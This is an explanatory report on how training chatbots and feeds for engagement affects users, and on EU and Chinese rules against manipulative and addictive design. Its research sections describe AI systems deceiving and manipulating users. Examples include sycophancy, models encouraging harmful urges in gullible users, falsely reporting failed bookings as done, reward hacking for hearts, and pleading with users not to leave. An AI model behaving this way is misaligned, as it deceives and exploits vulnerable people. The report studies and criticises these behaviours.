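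The model adapts to a user during a conversation, normally without retraining, because its input includes everything the user has written so far. A general tendency acquired in training, such as agreeing with people who seem unsure of themselves, can therefore lead to very different replies for different people.

### Engagement gains in live products

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, was an early adopter. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a chatbot that wrote four candidate replies to each message. A smaller model, trained on past conversations, predicted how engaging each one would be, and the app sent the winner. In live tests this made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers also followed new users for 30 days, comparing three versions of the predictor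 with a chatbot that had none:

| What the smaller model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have remained after a month, a 30.3% increase would raise that to 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most increased retention least, so session length was a poor guide to whether people would come back. Star ratings were also little help. About 84% were the maximum of four stars, and a model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

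*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its AI assistant partly on predictions of which replies would get a "love" reaction. Meta gave this prediction a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Only about 0.1% of replies had received one before, so even the larger rise meant roughly three more love reactions per 10,000 replies. But the assistant's overall tone became more positive and "bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests.

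People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the model began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because saying goodbye was an easier way to get hearts than giving responses that deserved them.

A longer Meta project concerned the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions launched between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Predictions of whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up helped select training examples.

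The remaining version exploited errors in its reward. The reward model trained on user conversations scored this version's replies higher than those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats any rate above 65% as a warning.

Some of the project's gains probably came from a better product. Over successive versions, the characters became less likely to break their creators' instructions, and needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. A week of usage data can't show how much users were responding to such improvements rather than to flattery.

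### The targeted-manipulation experiment

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn from simulated users who reward harmful replies, which none of these companies had set out to do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated model.

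They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for an urge such as gambling, theft or violence | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel or table, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
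| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some where users wanted advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and advised her on how to avoid detection.

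In the first tests, every simulated user rewarded such replies. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would mark down a chatbot that encouraged their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The rest were described as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising nearly everyone else properly. It did so by exploiting ratings that were already flawed, not by shifting users' preferences, which stayed fixed throughout.

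The model could also use clues unrelated to gullibility. In another test the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red. When the opening messages contained no clue, it used the user's next message to tell the groups apart, though less accurately. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

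These further tests used equal numbers of gameable and other users, which makes targeting much easier. Suppose a harmful reply gains one rating point with a gameable user and loses one with anybody else. It raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. With equal groups, any clue that a user is gameable is enough. When only 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 49 to 1 against, so the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The profiles in the 2% test stated the trait almost outright. Real people give weaker clues, although a long conversation, or a memory of earlier ones, could supply many.

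### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though they showed the failed booking and the filter's instructions described hiding errors as deceptive.

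Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. Models trained on gameable feedback often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harm in therapy conversations. A tester who doesn't resemble a gameable user will mostly see good behaviour.

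The experiment used small models that are now old, but larger Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users. Bookings always failed, and users who took a risk on the chatbot's advice always had a good experience. The results show that models trained this way can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not how large that minority is or how often real products do this. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a few real users who reward bad advice would be enough. They also tried training on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, but this did not significantly increase harm, apparently because the training became unstable.

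Other research has tested real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which models trained on people's judgements became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google had reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model. People in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, money or health with a chatbot. The paper measures separately how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people change their beliefs or decisions. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Measuring both is useful because manipulative techniques can fail, and a simulated user's high rating doesn't show whether the same words would have influenced a real person.

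### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of honesty. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

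OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had not tested specifically for sycophancy before launch. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

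This is good evidence that approval signals can make a deployed chatbot worse, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment targeted a minority of users, whereas this flattery was widespread enough for users and journalists to notice within days. If it had reached only 2% of users, it might have lasted much longer. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

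A *New York Times* investigation in November 2025 drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to ProPakistani's summary, *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. The company overruled the team after A/B tests showed that people were more likely to return. OpenAI, by contrast, says that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

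The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder. These cases can't show how many crises the chatbot caused or made worse, or how many it helped people through. The April update can't account for all of them either, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was receiving worrying emails from users by March.

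OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong, quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, said the company looks at whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The defence is reasonable up to a point. People return to a good dictionary because it is useful, and counting return visits doesn't reward a chatbot for prolonging a conversation.

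People may return to a chatbot even when it gives them bad advice. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to take steps to repair it. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than a non-flattering one did. Yet participants trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings or intended reuse would therefore have picked the flattering one.

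### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation just as someone tries to leave. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes such tactics among the dark patterns that a chatbot can create with words alone. Some users say goodbye, which makes the moment easy to recognise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in each set included a farewell, with a higher share among longer conversations.

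The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, the researchers sent a farewell, and they classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Replies that used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure were common on five of the apps:

| App | Farewells that met emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
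| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without pressing them to stay. The audit doesn't show why the others didn't. Chai had published its method of choosing replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so engagement training alone doesn't explain the ranking well. However, Chai's system may have changed since 2023. Some of the pleading could also come from role play, since many characters in romances beg a lover to stay, and a model trained on those stories may imitate them.

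To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Users who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who got the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, while the time increased about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Four blunter tactics, including guilt and pretending to grab the user's arm, also kept people longer, but not by as much.

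Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. Among 250 conversations that continued, 75% of participants said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". When people keep typing because they don't want to be rude to software, their engagement clearly conflicts with what they want.

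A few extra messages in a paid experiment don't necessarily mean heavier use over a month. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. A company that measured only the current session would count the extra messages without detecting these reactions.

### A month with a chatbot

Other researchers have followed people for weeks to find out how chatbots affect loneliness and dependence. One of these trials came about after OpenAI developed a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in 2024, which led to the research. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that outside testers thanked the voice more often than they had thanked the text version, and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

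OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then recruited 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that people who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their initial scores. However, the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but not the time people spent chatting. A bad month, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

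Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. It also provides little evidence about heavy use, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day.

The comparison between randomly assigned voices is more informative about design. People given an expressive, "engaging" voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. At the same level of use, they were less dependent than the text group. This suggests that a more engaging chatbot need not create more dependence, although comparing people at equal levels of use is hard to interpret when the voice itself increased use.

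Earlier studies found benefits. Fang and colleagues cite several in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one suggesting that it might help prevent suicide. De Freitas and colleagues, who criticise the farewell tactics, had earlier found that companions could relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. Relief after a conversation is a benefit, but it may not last.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by varying how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged friendship. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make its replies warmer and more personal or cooler and more formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation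 and returned a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A company that trained its chatbot on first impressions would therefore greatly overestimate how much people value friendliness, although even the later ratings favoured it. Attachment grew over the month. Users of the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference widened. They didn't find the chatbot any more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

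Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate levels of friendliness, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for how much they sought a relationship with the user, and found a rise of about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Another AI model assigned the scores, which can't show whether companies were training for engagement. On the trial's scale, where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the friendliest version, the typical 2025 model was at 0.28.

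## Rules on manipulation and addictive design in the European Union and China

The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025, but the ban is narrow, and an ordinary engagement-ranked feed probably doesn't break it. The EU has instead put pressure on feeds through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed another law that would let adults switch off addictive features. China has prohibited algorithms that induce addiction since 2022, in one broad clause that leaves much to the regulator's discretion.

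### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act lists uses of AI that are illegal throughout the EU, two of which concern manipulation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission adopted guidelines on interpreting them two days later. These non-binding guidelines break each ban into conditions, and an AI system is illegal only if it meets all the conditions of a ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the conditions in tables.

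| Condition | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially | Same |
| Impaired decision | People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and so make one they otherwise would not have made | No such condition |
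| Harm | Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Same |

A recommender is an AI system under the Act, whose definition covers software that infers from its input how to generate recommendations. It is harder to decide whether a recommender uses a forbidden technique. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, as when an image flashes past too quickly to notice, and feeds do not need them. The ban also covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback can be gamed, as happened in the targeted-manipulation experiment with simulated chatbot users.

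The technique doesn't have to be secret either. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. Some philosophers define manipulation more narrowly and require it to be covert.

Even so, sorting posts by predicted engagement is probably not a manipulative technique on its own. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* highlights personalised advertising, and the guidelines don't treat personalisation as manipulative in itself. Recital 29 makes a similar allowance for common, lawful commercial practices. A feed is closer to being manipulative if it has learned that sad videos hold a lonely viewer's attention and keeps showing them to her.

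To meet the next two conditions, a regulator would have to show that the feed impaired this viewer's ability to decide, and that she would otherwise have put the phone down. The experiments with chronological feeds found that ranking changes behaviour, but this doesn't prove impairment, because better content can also keep people longer. Evidence that people overuse their apps is of little help unless it shows that the ranking is responsible.

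The harm must also be significant. The guidelines count psychological harm, and recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time, so a feed that deepened someone's depression over several months could qualify. The average effects in the deactivation experiments are far too small to show significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if it focused on a vulnerable group, such as users with depression, but it would then need evidence that the ranking had harmed that group.

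An ordinary feed therefore probably escapes the ban because of the conditions on decisions and harm. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if a company released the trained chatbot that helped a simulated pharmacist plan thefts from work to real people. A companion app that displays pleas for its user not to leave falls in between. The pleas look manipulative, but the most effective version kept people for an extra 82 seconds, which would count as significant harm only if someone showed that the extra time led to something worse.

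Article 5(1)(b) is easier to use on behalf of children, because it doesn't require an impaired decision. The guidelines give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Article 5(1)(b) would not help the lonely viewer, because the guidelines treat loneliness as something anybody may experience, not as a "specific social or economic situation". Exploiting loneliness can still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

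A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

### The interface ban and the option without profiling

The DSA has a simpler rule on manipulation. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require proof of harm. In October 2025 the Commission charged Facebook and Instagram with breaches that included deceptive interface designs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*.

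Article 25 has two large gaps. It covers only online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that store users' content and make it public. A film-streaming service or a companion chatbot that keeps its conversations private would normally not be covered. It also excludes any practice covered by EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive, from 2005, applies to nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers, so the exclusion could take much of what Article 25 seems to prohibit out of its scope.

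Article 38 gives people some control over how content is ranked. It requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The platform doesn't have to make the version without profiling the default.

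The version without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the viewer's area and around the world. A feed like this no longer targets the viewer's own weaknesses, but other people's engagement still determines which videos rank highest.

Choosing a feed without profiling also does little for users if the app does not save their choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled on a complaint by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to make the option of a feed without profiling easy to find and to keep users' choice when they reopened the app.

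### The case against TikTok

Under the DSA's most important rules for feeds, very large platforms must assess every year the "systemic risks" that arise from the design and use of their services. As Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains, Article 34 names several kinds, including foreseeable effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which can include changing the recommender.

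These duties are much easier for a regulator to enforce than the AI Act's ban. The Commission has to show only that the company assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, not that a feed harmed a particular person or impaired anyone's decision.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of TikTok, which 170 million people in the EU use, breaches EU law. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission says that constant new content puts users on "autopilot" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. It also found that TikTok's own assessment disregarded signs of such behaviour, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night.

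The Commission also considered TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective, because its screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and its parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

A TikTok spokesperson, quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The company can inspect the Commission's files and reply before any final decision. If it loses, the fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at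 about $11 billion.

The Commission based its views on TikTok's internal documents and data, a review of research and interviews with experts. The full findings were still unpublished in early March, so outsiders couldn't check much of this. Independent research supports the criticism of the screen-time tools. In a trial, daily limits that people mostly couldn't override on the spot reduced app use, and a reminder that disappears with one tap is a much weaker tool.

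The claim about autopilot is harder to judge. It fits what researchers know about habits and about content that people keep watching without deciding to, but the announcement mentions no experiment that removed infinite scroll from TikTok and measured the effect. The warning signs are also ambiguous, since a nurse on night shifts may open the app during every break, including at three in the morning, and be content. The night-time figures for children are more persuasive because few 13-year-olds have a good reason to watch videos at that hour.

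The law firm Slaughter and May asks how a platform can obey the DSA while pursuing its legitimate aim of attracting and engaging users. The Commission's findings only partly answer this question. They list features the Commission objects to and signs it wants companies to monitor, but the announcement doesn't specify how much compulsive use is too much.

In July the Commission issued further preliminary findings, on TikTok's protection of minors, and on 6 November it addressed the "rabbit hole" effect. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. "Rabbit hole" does not refer to political extremism here. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) adds that, in the Commission's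 view, TikTok had failed to assess how such recommendations could lead to repeated exposure.

What the Commission alleges about TikTok's feed is now close to the invented case of the lonely viewer. The Commission doesn't have to decide whether anyone at TikTok intended the effect. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects the reasoning to matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds, since they all rank content partly by users' past behaviour.

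*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok's feed drew children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Such research shows that the feed can do this, but not how often. Dittmer wants binding design rules because case-by-case enforcement could produce quick fixes.

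The pace of the TikTok case partly supports that argument. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach its first findings on addictive design, and all its findings on design are still preliminary. The case may also end without a ruling, as the part on advertising transparency did in December 2025, when TikTok settled it through binding commitments.

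### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would address the same features through consumer law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still change or reject it, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes enforcement as the main reason for this change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

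Consumer law protects people when they make a "transactional decision", which once meant something like a purchase. Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. According to Sibony and colleagues, this consolidates an interpretation that had already emerged under the old directive. A company can therefore treat consumers unfairly by getting them to keep using a service, such as a free feed, even if they never pay anything.

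Article 10 would prohibit any business from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the article would apply to shops, games and chatbots as well as platforms. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

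The proposal is weaker on targeted influence. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains only narrower bans. Advertisers could not use profiling to target people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use especially sensitive data such as health records. The first ban might cover the practice described in the leaked Facebook document about reaching teenagers who felt "worthless". Targeting a 30-year-old in the same mood might fall outside both bans, unless a guess about mood counted as health data.

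Lonely adults might also struggle to qualify as vulnerable. Article 5(3) extends vulnerability beyond age and disability to personal circumstances, an extension that Sibony and colleagues welcome, but the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the person's judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), replies that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour.

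### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers addictive design. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) paraphrases it as a rule that would require services to let adults disable features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". The words "reasonably foreseen" would extend the rule to features that nobody designed to be compulsive. A team that keeps whatever wins its A/B tests could not defend itself by saying it only wanted more watch time, if it should have expected compulsive use to result.

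The features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks. 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese newspaper report on the draft, adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. Neither account lists the ranking of content. If the final law follows these lists, a user who turned off autoplay would still see the videos predicted to hold their attention longest. On a very large platform, they could also switch to the version without profiling, but that would be a separate setting under a different law.

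Article 17 also applies to some interactions with AI. According to 张's report, users could switch off functions in which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to encourage them to continue. This is easy to apply to a general assistant that has started to act like a friend, but the simulated relationship is a companion app's whole product, so an off switch might leave nothing to use. A more practical, narrower reading would let users turn off pleas to stay when they say goodbye, or messages asking where they have been. Kirk's team showed that a general friendliness setting is also technically possible, at least for a company with access to the model's internal activity.

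The main dispute is over whether attention-maximising features should be on by default. The Commission considered requiring companies to keep them off for everyone until a user turned them on. It rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers. If only one user in ten changed the setting, autoplay would be on for 90% of users under the Commission's proposal and for 10% under the option it rejected.

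The worry about consumers' experience has some basis, since people with good self-control gain little from having to turn autoplay back on. But they would lose only a few seconds, while a person who overuses the app with autoplay on may lose hours. The argument about business models is harder to accept from the user's point of view, because part of the revenue at stake comes from the unwanted use that the law is supposed to reduce.

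EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had already asked for the stricter rule. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. This is limited evidence of public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and the percentage excludes those who wanted no action. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, but these respondents were also self-selected.

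Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to blame the privacy rules. This is a good argument against badly designed switches, but it doesn't support the opt-in. Cookie banners exist because companies need permission first, and a company that needed permission for autoplay would have the same reason to pester people. The ban on repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision would help under either rule, as would Article 29, which prohibits designs that undermine compliance.

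She also objects that a company could cite its off switch as a defence for addictive features that might already be illegal as manipulation under Article 10, and she wants the law to rule this defence out. Expanding consumer law would also narrow Article 25 of the DSA, which excludes practices that consumer law covers. Lawmakers trying to strengthen both regulators' powers could therefore accidentally shift a case from one regulator to the other.

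The evidence on whether an off switch would work is mixed. Most people in the trial of daily limits used them without being paid to, which suggests that many would use a good switch. But they had help choosing their limits, whereas an ordinary user would have to find the setting alone, perhaps after months of using the feed with little reason to look for it.

### The objections from industry

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission during the consultation that existing law deals with these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* grants that this argument has "surface appeal", since the DSA already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok urged the EU in its submission to enforce existing laws before adding new ones. TikTok preferred rules based on the risk to minors over blanket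 bans on features, and defended personalisation as useful to consumers and small businesses.

The companies are right that the laws overlap, and the TikTok case shows that the Commission can already pursue addictive design on the largest platforms. But the risk duties don't apply to services with fewer than 45 million monthly users, and Article 25 doesn't cover most games and companion apps. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) consider both the DSA's scope and its enforcement insufficient to prevent harmful design. TikTok's position is also in some tension with its promise to fight the Commission's use of the existing law by every available means, though a company can consistently prefer one set of rules and deny that it broke them.

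ITIF also predicts arbitrary enforcement. This is a more serious complaint than its objection about diagnosis, because someone has to decide which features a company should have foreseen would encourage compulsive use. An A/B test that measures only time spent can't settle that question, so regulators might have to ask companies to survey users too. If companies only have to provide a switch, a wrong decision does less harm, because people who like the feature can keep it.

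According to 张's report, the Commission estimates that the whole proposal would save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, and €13.7 billion a year including the value of lost time. Companies would spend about €678 million a year on compliance. These figures cover everything from subscription traps to loot boxes, so they are a poor guide to the effects of Article 17 alone. Lost time seems to account for over a third of the annual benefit, and valuing it requires assuming how much of their use people would rather have avoided.

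### Stricter rules for children

For minors, the Commission accepts the approach it rejected for adults. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that are accessible to minors to ensure a high level of safety for them, and the Commission published guidelines on this requirement in July 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's summary, platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default and silence notifications during sleeping hours. They should not expose minors to endless scrolling or to notifications timed to win back their attention. The guidelines also encourage platforms to extend these protections to adults.

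In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a separate law for children. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) describes plans to ban children under 13 from social media and to require companies to make their platforms safe for older minors. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. Until now the Commission has had to address addictive features under the DSA's broader language about well-being and safety.

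The two proposals depend on each other. The Digital Fairness Act would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s and keep virtual currencies off by default for them, but it leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. Without age checks, default protections reach only the children whose age the company knows, but such checks may also require adults to prove their age to get the ordinary version of a feed.

A minimum age would not protect a 15-year-old who is still allowed on the platform. Verfassungsblog argues that bans also weaken the incentive to improve platforms, and that changing the design is more sustainable than keeping most children out. Bans and design rules can coexist, as they do in the Commission's plans. But a government that has promised voters a ban may find it harder to interest them in design rules, such as those on notification settings.

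### China's rules on recommendations and human-like AI

China has explicitly banned addictive algorithms since 1 March 2022, when its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect. Article 8 prohibits companies from setting up models that break the law or violate ethics, for example by inducing users to become addicted or to spend too much. It protects adults as well as children, and a regulator need not prove deception, an impaired decision or significant harm. The text doesn't define addiction. Article 18 also bans using recommendations to induce internet addiction in minors.

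Article 17 of the Chinese provisions is stronger in one respect than Article 38 of the DSA, because it requires recommendation services of any size to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users can also choose or delete the labels the system has attached to them. A user labelled as interested in sad videos could, in principle, remove that label and keep her other recommendations.

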